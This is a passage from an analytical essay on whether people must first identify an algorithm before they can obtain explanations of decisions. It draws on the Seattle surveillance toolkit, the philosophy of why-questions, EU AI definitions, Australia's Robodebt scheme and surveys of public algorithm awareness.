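For a plate reader, the answer to at least the first, third and fourth questions is yes. The user reaches one of three verdicts: the technology is probably an automated decision system, it could be a surveillance tool but is probably not an automated decision system, or it is probably neither. The verdicts include "probably" because the plain language is imprecise, although the team also wanted the vagueness. It hoped that organisers would look into borderline cases, including some uses of Microsoft Excel, that a strict definition might exclude. Researchers dispute the definitions anyway, as the next section explains. The team also avoided asking whether a machine can "see", because comparisons with human abilities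 encourage people to count only sophisticated, human-like technology as AI.

A second sheet contains questions for officials and vendors. Has anyone other than the manufacturer tested the system's accuracy? How well does it work where the city will use it? How do operators learn to recognise its errors? Some questions concern technical failures, and others concern injustices that can occur even when the system works as intended. The partner groups asked for tough questions that officials could answer, because they wanted information rather than to embarrass anyone.

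The 2019 prototype also had an interactive demonstration of facial recognition. The team ran photographs of ten celebrities through a program called OpenFace, which compared them with a database of 60 celebrity photographs and displayed the eight closest matches for each. Celebrities with darker skin got higher similarity scores than those with lighter skin, which Katell and colleagues considered consistent with earlier evidence of bias. A high score is not necessarily an error, since the highest, 1.384, was for two photographs of the same man, the basketball player LeBron James. The demonstration can illustrate the problem, but ten faces are too few to measure it. The team also worried that showing people inaccurate facial recognition might suggest that accurate facial recognition would be fine. The released toolkit has a worksheet and a diagram of how such systems fit together, but no demonstration.

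The ACLU branch published the toolkit in May 2020. A month later, members of local civil rights groups met by video for an hour and tried it on software that assesses defendants before trial, a facial recognition app and a COVID-19 contact tracing app. They said they could use the materials whatever their technical background. Most found the questions very useful, and some were surprised by how many more things the flowchart helped them recognise as automated decision systems.

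However, the team had chosen the three technologies in advance, so the workshop could show only that people recognised an algorithm in something they had already heard of. The flowchart has the same limitation, because users must start with a particular technology. Seattle residents could choose one from the master list, but a refused loan applicant has a letter from the bank that doesn't name a technology to put through the flowchart.

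### A claim made in half a sentence

Katell and colleagues distinguish their toolkit from methods in explainable AI. They describe it as a tool for first identifying the presence of an algorithm, which they call "a necessary prerequisite to pursuing explainability". They do not develop the point further.

Miller's survey is the only work on explainable AI that they cite there. It is an odd choice to represent the field's methods, since Miller did not propose one and shares their complaint about researchers who neglect their audience. It still suits their purpose, because even Miller assumed that the person asking for an explanation knows about the program.

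The claim does not reappear in the same form. In *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, Katell and colleagues (2020) focus on what they learned from working with community groups: many worthwhile interventions are not technical, organisations benefit most from materials made for their own locality, and talk of "bias" can distract people from asking whether a technology should be used at all. They do not cite Miller. In the 2021 paper, Krafft and colleagues write that "identification is a first step towards intervention". The ACLU of Washington is more cautious still, writing on the flowchart's web page that it "can be an important first step".

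Between 2019 and 2021, the goal changed from explanation to intervention, such as persuading a council to reject a system. The wording also changed from a "necessary prerequisite" to a "first step", which is weaker because people can sometimes reach a goal without taking the usual first step. The change of goal makes sense for a team that wanted to help activists, and nothing suggests that the researchers decided their earlier claim was wrong. But the change leaves only half a sentence of a preprint to support the claim about explainability, so the claim depends on whether a good argument can be found for it.

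### The missing argument

The Seattle case suggests how such an argument would go:

1. An explanation is useful to an affected person if it helps her contest the decision, adapt so that she gets a better result next time, or object to the way the organisation makes such decisions.
2. To get a useful explanation, she has to ask a question about the actual cause of the decision, and put it to a body that can answer.
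3. If an algorithm contributed to the decision, it is part of the actual cause.
4. Nobody can ask about an algorithm they do not know of.
5. Therefore, an affected person has to identify the algorithm before she can get a useful explanation of the decision.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) gives a good reason to accept step 1. He holds that explaining something means giving an audience the information it needs for a justified understanding, and that what counts as justified depends on the audience's goals. For example, if someone wants to build a Lego model of Hogwarts like his, he has to give instructions they can follow, and it isn't enough for them to feel that they understand.

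The three goals in step 1 do not depend on the algorithm to the same extent, though. If the applicant to the invented bank learns that £35,000 would have been enough, she can act on that whether a clerk or a computer applied the rule. She can also contest a false record of a missed payment without knowing how the bank used it. Even to object to the three-point deduction, she needs to know only that the bank has a fixed rule, which could be in a clerk's rule book.

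Knowing about the software matters more when a clerk would be unlikely to make the same error, such as attaching another customer's record to her file because the names are similar. It also matters if she plans to write to the bank to explain why she missed the payment. A clerk might be moved by her letter, but the formula has no input for it. And if the bank bought its software, the right company to ask may be a vendor she has never heard of. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore sound for some complaints and too strong for others.

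### What a why-question takes for granted

Step 4 looks like common sense, but the philosophy of questions can define its scope exactly. In "Why-Questions" (1966), Sylvain Bromberger pointed out that a why-question presupposes the statement that follows the "why". If the lift is working, "Why is the lift out of order?" has no correct answer, and the only proper response is to correct the person who asked.

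Bas van Fraassen developed the idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treated a why-question as a combination of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the statement the person wants explained. X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives and serves the same purpose as the foils in Miller's account. R is the relevance relation, which determines what counts as a reason. An answer has the form "P, rather than the rest of X, because A". The question presupposes that P is true, that the alternatives in X are false, and that at least one true statement A is relevant in the way R requires. In van Fraassen's terms, a question "arises" for someone only if what she already accepts implies the first two presuppositions and does not rule out the third.

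The refused applicant could ask either of two questions:

| | "Why did the system refuse me?" | "Why didn't I get the loan?" |
|---|---|---|
| Topic (P) | The system refused me | I didn't get the loan |
| If a clerk made the decision | P is false and the question has no answer | P is true and the question has an answer |
| If she has never heard of a system | The question does not arise for her | The question arises |

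The left-hand column supports step 4. An applicant who has never heard of a system does not believe that one refused her, so she is in no position to ask why it did. As the right-hand column shows, she can still ask why she did not get the loan, which requires no beliefs about how the bank decides. A correct answer may be that the bank's software gave her a score of 3 when she needed 4, and that explanation would make her aware of the algorithm.

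She cannot count on that because her question leaves Van Fraassen's third element, R, open, so the bank can choose what kind of reason to give. "Because you missed a payment" is true and relevant, but it does not reveal that a formula was used. If she knew about the formula, she could ask why it deducts three points for a missed payment, and the same reply would not answer that question.

A presupposition also has to be true, but the person asking does not have to know that it is. Someone who only suspects that software was involved can ask, "Did a computer decide this, and if so, why did it refuse me?" Step 4 should therefore say that people can ask about an algorithm only if they suspect it was involved.

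People may not suspect that an algorithm is involved if they already have an explanation that satisfies them. In an earlier essay, "An Approach to Explanation" (1962), Bromberger described the predicament of a person who believes that a question has a right answer but cannot think of one that survives her own objections, and who therefore has a reason to keep asking. An applicant who assumes that a clerk disliked the look of her finances is not in this predicament, because her answer satisfies her even though it is wrong. Seattle's staff may have been in much the same position as the applicant, since anyone content to call a plate reader a camera has no reason to ask further.

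### Who has to do the identifying?

The preprint states no limits on its claim, so it should apply to everyone who wants an explanation, including an engineer who is looking for a fault in a scoring model and already knows that the model exists. This does not refute the claim, because a necessary condition can already be met, but it makes the claim trivial for developers. The claim is less trivial for organisations that buy their technology. Katell and colleagues note that vendors often refuse to reveal how their products work, and a city that thinks it has bought a camera will not look for a way to explain character recognition. The defensible version of the claim is that whoever explains an algorithm must first know which algorithm to explain.

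The person who receives the explanation may not need to know about the algorithm beforehand. Suppose the bank's letter states that an automated system scored the application at 3, that approval required 4, and that an income of £35,000 would have been enough. The same sentence tells the applicant that there was an algorithm and why it refused her, without her having to ask. Some public bodies go further and start the conversation themselves. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), for example, guides government staff in seeking the views of affected communities before they adopt an AI system.

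This objection shows that identification need not be a separate, earlier stage, but two weaker claims still hold. First, an explanation of an algorithm has to include the fact that an algorithm was used, or the reader will take it for an explanation of something else, such as a clerk's judgement. Second, an unrequested explanation depends on the goodwill or legal obligations of the organisation that sends it, so somebody still has to ask when the organisation keeps quiet.

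The person who identifies an algorithm could be a regulator, a journalist or a campaigner. In 2016, ProPublica reporters examined COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants in US courts will reoffend, and reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Lazar cites the program as an example of secrecy because its workings belong to a private company. A defendant can benefit from such an investigation without having heard of the software. The toolkit is likewise intended for organisers who speak for other people.

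The affected person doesn't have to identify the algorithm herself if someone else does, but what others learn about a system may not be enough for her own case. If a newspaper reports that a bank uses a scoring formula, a customer who wants to appeal a refusal still has to find out whether the formula played any part in it.

People who rely on others to identify algorithms also depend on how carefully those others look. Seattle's master list named technologies whose algorithms the staff had missed. The city now counts AI directly. In April 2026, the Seattle Information Technology Department's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) informed the council that 22 approved AI products were in active use, not including pilot projects. The department counts a product only if it is "primarily" AI software, so a product that contains a learned model but mainly does something else could be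 left out. Staff missed the same kind of case before. In May, Mayor Katie Wilson announced plans in *Seattle's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision* (2026) for a public register showing how the city's AI tools work. How much the register helps will depend partly on whether it uses the same test.

### Reasons owed in any case

A more fundamental objection is that the argument puts the burden on the wrong person. If a bank owes its customers reasons for a refusal, it owes them whether a clerk, a committee or a computer made the decision. The applicant should not have to discover the software before she is entitled to an answer. Kate Vredenburgh has defended an individual right to explanation, and Lazar adds a duty to the public as a whole, which applies whether or not anyone has found an algorithm. In his view, organisations that govern people must be able to explain their decisions well enough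 for reasonably competent members of the community to determine whether they are being governed legitimately.

This seems right, so someone can be owed an explanation without having identified the algorithm. But they may need to identify it to tell whether the explanation they receive is a good one. The bank might reply, "We considered your circumstances carefully and decided that the risk was too high." If software rejected the application because 3 is less than 4, nobody considered the applicant's circumstances. Knowing about the software would let her challenge the reply, which she has no reason to doubt if she believes that a clerk read her file.

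The duty to the public that Lazar describes has a similar limit. Community members can judge whether an organisation uses its power legitimately only if they can find out how it uses that power, and Lazar writes that "one cannot reach a justified understanding of a secret". He is writing about systems that companies conceal deliberately, but residents who read Seattle officials' account of a technology could have been left just as unaware of the algorithm inside it, even though the officials concealed nothing. Katell and colleagues call this a crisis of legibility. Designers at Lancaster University also use the word "legibility" in their work on signalling AI to its users.

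The original claim of "a necessary prerequisite to pursuing explainability" holds only in a much narrower form. If an organisation does not say unprompted that an algorithm took part in a decision, the affected person, or someone acting for her, has to suspect this before anyone can ask what the algorithm contributed. She may get other explanations of the decision without suspecting an algorithm, and some of them will be all she needs.

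People can object to plate readers because they record drivers' movements, and get them halted, without knowing that software reads the plates. Axios reported in *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026) that Mayor Wilson halted the city's readers in mid-March 2026 as part of a review of its surveillance tools and data practices. University of Washington researchers had found that federal agencies were gaining access to sensitive information from such systems, and more than a dozen community groups wanted the city to shut down its cameras and readers for good. A driver whom police stop because the software confused her Arizona plate with one from Pennsylvania has a different complaint. The city's rules on storing and sharing data would not explain the mistake, and if she thinks an officer misread the plate, she will not know to ask about the software.

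## What counts as an algorithm, and what role can it play in a decision?

Whether a decision involved an algorithm depends on how broadly the word is defined. The invented bank's formula, 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, is an algorithm in the broad sense because a computer follows it to turn an application into a score. Yet if the bank's managers wrote the formula themselves, they could probably tell the refused applicant that no artificial intelligence was used, and be correct under EU law. Even when everyone agrees that an algorithm was present, it may have done anything from fetching a record to making the decision.

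### Learned models and written rules

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system fairly narrowly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may keep learning once in use, but it doesn't have to. The word "infers" is important, and *Recital 12*, on the European Commission's website, explains that the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons".

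The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify machine learning as AI. They also include expert systems for medical diagnosis, of the kind that began with MYCIN, because these systems draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded. They exclude, for example, database searches, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and forecasts that simply repeat a past average. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

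Some of the examples in the Commission's guidelines are hard to reconcile. One passage counts early medical expert systems as AI, while another mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". The guidelines list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, criticises the definition for leaving many questions unanswered, although a company that breaks the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

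Suppose two banks use the same scoring formula. At one, managers chose the weights, 2 and −3, in a meeting. At the other, software derived the same weights from the records of earlier borrowers. Both banks give an applicant a score of 3 and refuse her. The first formula falls outside the Act's definition. There is a stronger case that the second falls inside it, but this is uncertain because the guidelines exclude some systems that rely on linear or logistic regression, two long-established ways of fitting weights to data. The Austrian employment algorithm used the logistic regression formula to turn its totals into percentages, so lawyers could argue about that one too. The two banks' formulas differ only in how their weights were chosen, and no explanation method can determine that from the scores.

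American definitions of an "automated decision system" tend to be broader. New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force on these systems, covered any computerised algorithm used to make decisions or help people make them, whether or not it involved machine learning. Katell and colleagues use a similar definition for their toolkit. Both banks' formulas would qualify, and so would a spreadsheet that a housing officer uses to rank applicants. The drawback is that such a definition also covers many systems that nobody needs to worry about. Katell and colleagues accept that simple calculators and thermostats are algorithmic, and designed their flowchart to identify the algorithms likely to do harm.

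People who write about AI policy often start from a different idea altogether. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 AI researchers whether six technologies were based on AI:

| Technology | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automatic licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photographs | 74% |
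| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

The researchers, who were volunteers mostly from mailing lists, agreed fairly well on everything except the vacuum cleaner. In a second survey, about two-thirds of respondents preferred definitions based on how well a system reasons or achieves its goals. Krafft and colleagues then read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour, and 15 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. People who expect AI to resemble a person can easily overlook a licence plate reader, as Seattle's staff did.

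Krafft and colleagues recommend the definition of AI that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was using in 2019. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't contain the word "infers", so even a formula written by hand might qualify.

A narrow definition makes sense in a law that places special duties on AI developers, since otherwise every payroll program would need the same paperwork as a facial recognition system. But it is a poor guide for someone who wants to know how an organisation made a decision about them, because simple arithmetic can do as much damage as a learned model. It did so on a very large scale in an Australian government debt scheme.

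### Robodebt: the harm done by an average

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim supposed overpayments of social security. According to the judge's summary in Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the government demanded money.

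An invented case shows what goes wrong. Suppose people on a benefit may earn A$150 a fortnight, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. A student works for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 each. She then claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing and correctly reports nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 that year. The calculation is:

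assumed fortnightly income = 13,000 / 26 = A$500

supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$2,275

She owes nothing, but the system would claim A$2,275 from her and could add a 10% penalty. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) held that officials should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits have casual or occasional work.

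The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Beach wrote of many documented cases in which a death was connected with one of these debts. In June 2026 he approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and an earlier settlement of A$112 million.

Robodebt would almost certainly not count as AI under the Commission's test, because it applied fixed rules that people had written and its central step was calculating an average. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* agreed that it was "not technically an AI system". An official list of government AI could therefore have left it out. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), avoided this gap by recommending that departments tell people whenever they automate decisions, explain the process in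 plain language, and let independent experts examine the "business rules and algorithms".

Robodebt also shows how an accurate explanation of a formula can mislead. A counterfactual explanation for the student would be that she would have had no debt if she had earned A$3,900 or less that year. This is true of the calculation, but it suggests that she earned too much, when the only error was the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. One sentence about that assumption would have let her spot the error. The debt notices gave no explanation, according to the inquiry's report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

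### From fetching a record to deciding alone

For years before 2015, the department had matched tax records with benefit records to choose about 20,000 files a year for checking. An officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact figures. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and wanted most cases to involve no staff. It left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The department was now using much the same comparison to decide who owed money, rather than to choose which files an officer should check.

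So people need to know what role an algorithm played, as well as that it was present. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on AI, lists five roles for automation, from helping to establish the facts to making the decision. The scale below has six roles, each illustrated with the same invented claim.

A man loses his job and claims housing benefit, which is open only to people with savings of £6,000 or less. He declares £1,000. Bank records show £7,000, because his name is also on an account that holds £6,000 of his mother's money. He is refused every time, but for different reasons:

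| Role of the software | What happens | What he needs to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving data | It fetches his bank balances. An official reads them and refuses the claim. | Which accounts it found, and why the official counted his mother's money |
| Flagging or sorting | It notices the mismatch and sends his claim for a fraud check. An official investigates and refuses. | Why his claim was chosen for a check and, separately, why the official refused it |
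| Scoring | It rates the risk of a false claim at 80 out of 100. An official considers the score along with the file. | What the score measures, what raised it, and how much it influenced the official |
| Recommending | It displays "refuse" and the official agrees. | The grounds for the recommendation, and whether the official looked into the joint account |
| Deciding subject to review | It refuses the claim. An official will look at it if he appeals. | The limit, the £7,000 figure, and what evidence would change the reviewer's mind |
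| Deciding alone | It refuses the claim and no official can reverse the result. | The limit and the figure, and who chose to count joint accounts in full |

The explanation methods described earlier suit only part of this scale. When the software only fetches balances, there is no model to explain. A feature attribution can show which inputs raised the score to 80, but not why an official who saw the score refused the claim. A counterfactual such as "your claim would have succeeded with recorded savings of £6,000 or less" fully explains the refusal only in the last two rows, where the software applies the limit itself.

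Flagging is easy to overlook because it may not affect the result. If the official had accepted that the money was his mother's, the man would have got his benefit after a delay of perhaps several weeks. An algorithm would have caused that delay, but nobody would have thought to explain an approval. If the software flags people from one neighbourhood more often than people from others, those people may all receive correct decisions and still have a good reason to complain.

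A program's place on the scale also depends on how people use it. The European Commission notes that a recommendation becomes a decision if an organisation applies it automatically, and European courts have had to rule on when a score counts as a decision. This can happen without any change to the software. If managers give staff two minutes per claim, the program's recommendation to refuse may in practice decide the claim, even though an official still clicks the button.

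### Do officials overrule the software?

One measure of a program's real role in a decision is how often staff depart from its advice. From 2014, employment offices in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Niklas and colleagues, in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

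Such a low figure does not prove that staff deferred to the program, because they may usually have agreed with its results. How officials respond when the software is wrong is more revealing. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), using data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores the risk to children reported to a child abuse hotline. A technical fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overruling the tool required a supervisor's approval.

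Two offices with different tasks can't show how officials behave in general, but they do suggest that "advice to a human decision-maker" can describe very different arrangements. In Poland, an explanation of the program's result would have covered nearly everything that determined a person's group, while in Allegheny County, an explanation of the score would have left out a human judgement that sometimes went against it. It would help a claimant to know both whether the official followed the advice in their case and how often officials reject it.

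### Explaining the people as well as the software

Some researchers conclude that the model is the wrong thing to explain. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that what people call AI systems are usually "Human-AI assemblages", in which people supply the inputs, interpret the outputs and act on them. They propose adding a record of who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why. In their invented example, the record shows a salesman two facts that are not in the model: most of his colleagues rejected the software's suggested price, and a director once sold at a loss because of the pandemic. They report that workers in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare found such records helpful for judging when to trust the software. Those workers used the software, though, and an organisation may be less willing to show the record to the people it makes decisions about.

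The anthropologist Nick Seaver had urged researchers to study "algorithmic systems" rather than algorithms alone. Geiger (2017), in *Beyond opening up the black box*, applies the idea to Wikipedia, where a program called AnomieBot collects requests for changes to articles and puts them in a queue for volunteers. The program does little more than search for a short piece of text, but someone who read its code would still not know which requests the volunteers accept, or why they prefer people not to edit articles about themselves. Geiger therefore adds the customs of the organisation that uses the software to Burrell's three causes of opacity.

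An explanation of everything involved in a decision may be no use to anyone. Geiger describes a professor, a composite of several real people, who wanted to reword their own Wikipedia article. Geiger enthusiastically explained at length the user accounts, discussion pages, tags and queues involved, and the professor lost interest on seeing how much effort it would take. A benefits office could likewise send a claimant its staff manual, training materials and ten years of policy papers without making the reason for a refusal any clearer. If every part of an organisation contributed to a decision, each part can also more easily blame the others.

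Lipton's difference condition lets us look for the cause in the whole arrangement of people and software without describing all of it, because the claimant's question determines which part to mention. Suppose the man's sister is on the same joint account and her claim succeeded. If the software recommended refusing both claims and a different official handled hers, the explanation is the difference between the officials. If the same official approved every claim the software passed, and it passed hers because it failed to find the account, the explanation is the difference in the data. Likewise, if someone asked why they received a Robodebt demand in 2017 but not in 2013, the main difference would be the evidence the department required, rather than the arithmetic. By 2017, the department treated the tax office's figures as enough to claim a debt, even if neither the employer nor the person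 had confirmed them.

The claimant may not be able to tell which of the six versions of his case is real, because the office could send him the same letter in all of them: "We have refused your claim because your savings are above the limit."

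## How often do people not know that an algorithm is involved?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people who receive a letter like the housing claimant's are wrong about whether software made the decision. Algorithm awareness is a person's knowledge that an algorithm is at work in something they use or are subject to, and researchers have mostly studied it among social media users. One small study of Facebook users stands out because it also recorded what people who were unaware of the algorithm believed instead.

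### Facebook users who blamed their friends

An algorithm selects which posts by friends and followed pages each user sees in Facebook's News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income. The interviews took place between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space.

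Before mentioning an algorithm, the researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a story with all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) were sure it would. They blamed missed posts on scrolling too quickly or not visiting often enough. The other 15 knew that Facebook filtered the feed. Most of them had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material to show. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news.

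Participants who knew about the filter had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than the others and did not have more friends, but they visited the site 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. All seven participants who managed a page or group knew, probably because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed's settings knew, though some of those who had adjusted them may have done so because they already suspected a filter.

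The researchers then showed everyone two columns, one with all their friends' recent posts and the other with only those Facebook had put in their feed. Fifteen of the 25 who had not known were very surprised by the difference in length. Eleven learned they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven of them had assumed that friends whose posts Facebook hid were not posting, and a few participants thought a friend had left the site. Some had concluded that a friend was deliberately keeping posts from them because the two were not close.

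Like the loan applicant who blames a clerk, these participants were already satisfied with their own explanation, so they had no reason to ask Facebook why they never heard from someone.

Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, especially those by family and close friends. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category, such as from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown". But they changed the status of only 17% of the individual posts they were asked to sort. By the end of the session, 21 participants had come to appreciate the filter. Many of the hidden posts were birthday messages, likes and comments between friends that did not concern the participants.

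Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had begun trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or being more careful about what they "liked". One felt "less snubbed" when her posts got little response, and another had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of learning about the algorithm from the effect of discussing Facebook with researchers for up to three hours. Experiments on labels and notices are better suited to separating the two.

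Even if the 40 had been a random sample, the margin of error around 62.5% would be about 15 percentage points either way. The figure is also more than a decade old. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) cites another early study, by Hamilton and colleagues, in which fewer than 25% of regular Facebook users knew about the filter. But the 18 YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60 interviewed for the 2020 paper generally knew that YouTube had a recommendation system, although they understood little about how it worked. All 18 were well educated, and a list of suggested videos is easier to notice than a missing post.

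### National surveys, from Norway to the United States

Larger surveys have usually asked people to rate their own awareness. In Norway, Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher asked internet users about algorithms that recommend content, target advertising and personalise news. Grant (2021) reports in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* that 41% said they had no awareness of algorithms and another 21% said they had little. Having no awareness was most common among the oldest people, and having little was most common among the least educated. The researchers sorted respondents into six types, from "the unaware" to "the critical". They use the same types in *Kjennskap til algoritmer* (2021), a book chapter based on surveys from 2016 and 2018, so the 41% figure probably dates from then.

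Other figures from that decade suggest that many people were unaware. *Managing Algorithms*, from the media researchers' association IAMCR, cites a January 2019 US survey in which 74% of respondents did not know that Facebook kept a list of their advertising preferences.

General awareness of AI has since become almost universal, at least in the United States, but recent American survey results vary widely depending on the question. The table combines a recognition test from *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), a Gallup poll of 3,975 adults (2025), and a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults from Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026).

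| Survey of US adults | Question or task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | Identify six everyday uses of AI | 30% got all six right |
| Gallup | Have you used an AI product in the past week? | 36% said yes |
| Gallup | Which of these six products have you used? (All contained AI.) | 99% had used at least one |
| Pew Research Center | How much have you heard or read about AI? | 96% said at least a little, including 48% who said a lot |
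| Pew Research Center | How often do you interact with AI? | 36% said at least several times a day |

Gallup concluded from its two results that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it. That figure depends on what Gallup counted as AI. The six products included navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps and streaming services, according to beSpacific's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, which quotes Axios. Someone may know that a computer produces the weather forecast but not call it AI. Gallup would count that person as unaware, although they know an algorithm is present.

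The recognition test is more convincing because it has right answers, but getting all six right is a demanding standard. If everyone had an 82% chance of getting each question right, and the answers were independent, about 30% of people would get a perfect score (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). The same result could therefore come from a population that usually recognises AI or from one in which a well-informed minority always recognises it and the rest hardly ever do.

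The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, though Pew changed the question's wording slightly in 2026. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and only 3% search engines. Someone who pictures a chatbot when they hear "AI" could have heard a lot about it without suspecting that their bank uses an algorithm to score loan applications.

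People can also be unsure about AI they encounter directly. *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on the same survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% did not, and 10% did not know whether they had.

Awareness differs by age and education in several countries. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in 2023 that awareness was greater among people with more education and higher incomes. Eder and Sehl's *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?* surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom in January 2021 and found that awareness of personalised news differed by age, gender and political interest. In a German survey by reframetech, a project on algorithms and society, 81% of people had heard the word "algorithm" and 88% had heard "artificial intelligence". Among people over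 60, the figures were 69% and 82%, and the gaps between levels of education were larger still.

The 2026 report shows a clear age difference in chatbot use rather than awareness. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with four in ten or fewer of those under 50. Younger people may therefore know more about AI in products they choose to use, but this does little to help them recognise software that a landlord or benefits office uses out of sight.

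### How the question changes the answer

A survey in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, home of the child abuse hotline model described earlier, shows how much a question's wording can matter. For *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, Lin, Schwanke and colleagues (2023) collected 1,566 completed questionnaires from residents in April and May 2021. They first asked whether people knew of any algorithms that the county or the city of Pittsburgh used to make or help make decisions. Only 8% said yes, and 25% were unsure.

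The researchers then listed local algorithms and asked which ones people had heard of before the survey. The smart traffic lights were ticked by 52% and the predictive policing tool by 29%, while 34% ticked nothing. So 66% said they had heard of at least one algorithm when shown the list, compared with 8% who knew of one on the earlier question.

Many residents had presumably heard of the traffic lights without thinking of them as an algorithm. In *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) warn that lay people often don't use the word "algorithm" themselves, so asking them about algorithms directly is unlikely to work well. They instead collected 45,448 app reviews, in which users described problems in their own words.

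The list may also have exaggerated people's knowledge. "Smart traffic lights" sounds familiar even to someone who has never read about Pittsburgh's, and every item on the list was real, so a person who ticked all of them would look perfectly informed. Adding an invented tool would have shown how often people tick a name they cannot know. If g is the share of people unfamiliar with a tool who tick it anyway, the share who really know it is

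k = (observed share − g) / (1 − g)

If g were 10%, the 52% for traffic lights would fall to 47%, and the 29% for predictive policing to 21%. The true value of g is unknown.

A survey can also reveal the algorithm before it measures awareness. AlgoSoc, which tracks Dutch opinion on AI, introduces its questions about recognising AI with a statement that many websites use it to show people more content and advertising they like. This gives all respondents the same definition, but it also informs those who did not know that websites did this. The survey can therefore measure how confident people feel about recognising AI, but not how many already knew that websites used it.

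The question about Sarah's story avoids both problems. People can answer it without knowing the word "algorithm", and it does not tell them that a filter exists. But researchers can use such a question only where they know what the system does, and interviewing people about their reasoning is expensive. These limits help explain why the most informative study had 40 participants, while the national surveys asked thousands of people to assess themselves.

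Even people who know about an algorithm may not notice its effect on them. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts and asked which posts they would like to read. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to sixth place or lower cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%. Yet participants rarely mentioned position when they explained their choices. If a survey had asked them whether the ranking affected them, most would have given sincere but wrong answers.

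### Seeing an algorithm that is not there

People can also believe in an algorithm that does not exist, or credit one with abilities it lacks. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about recent emotional events while a gauge called the E-meter moved on the screen. They told participants that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative the writing was, but the gauge moved up or down at random after each word of more than four letters.

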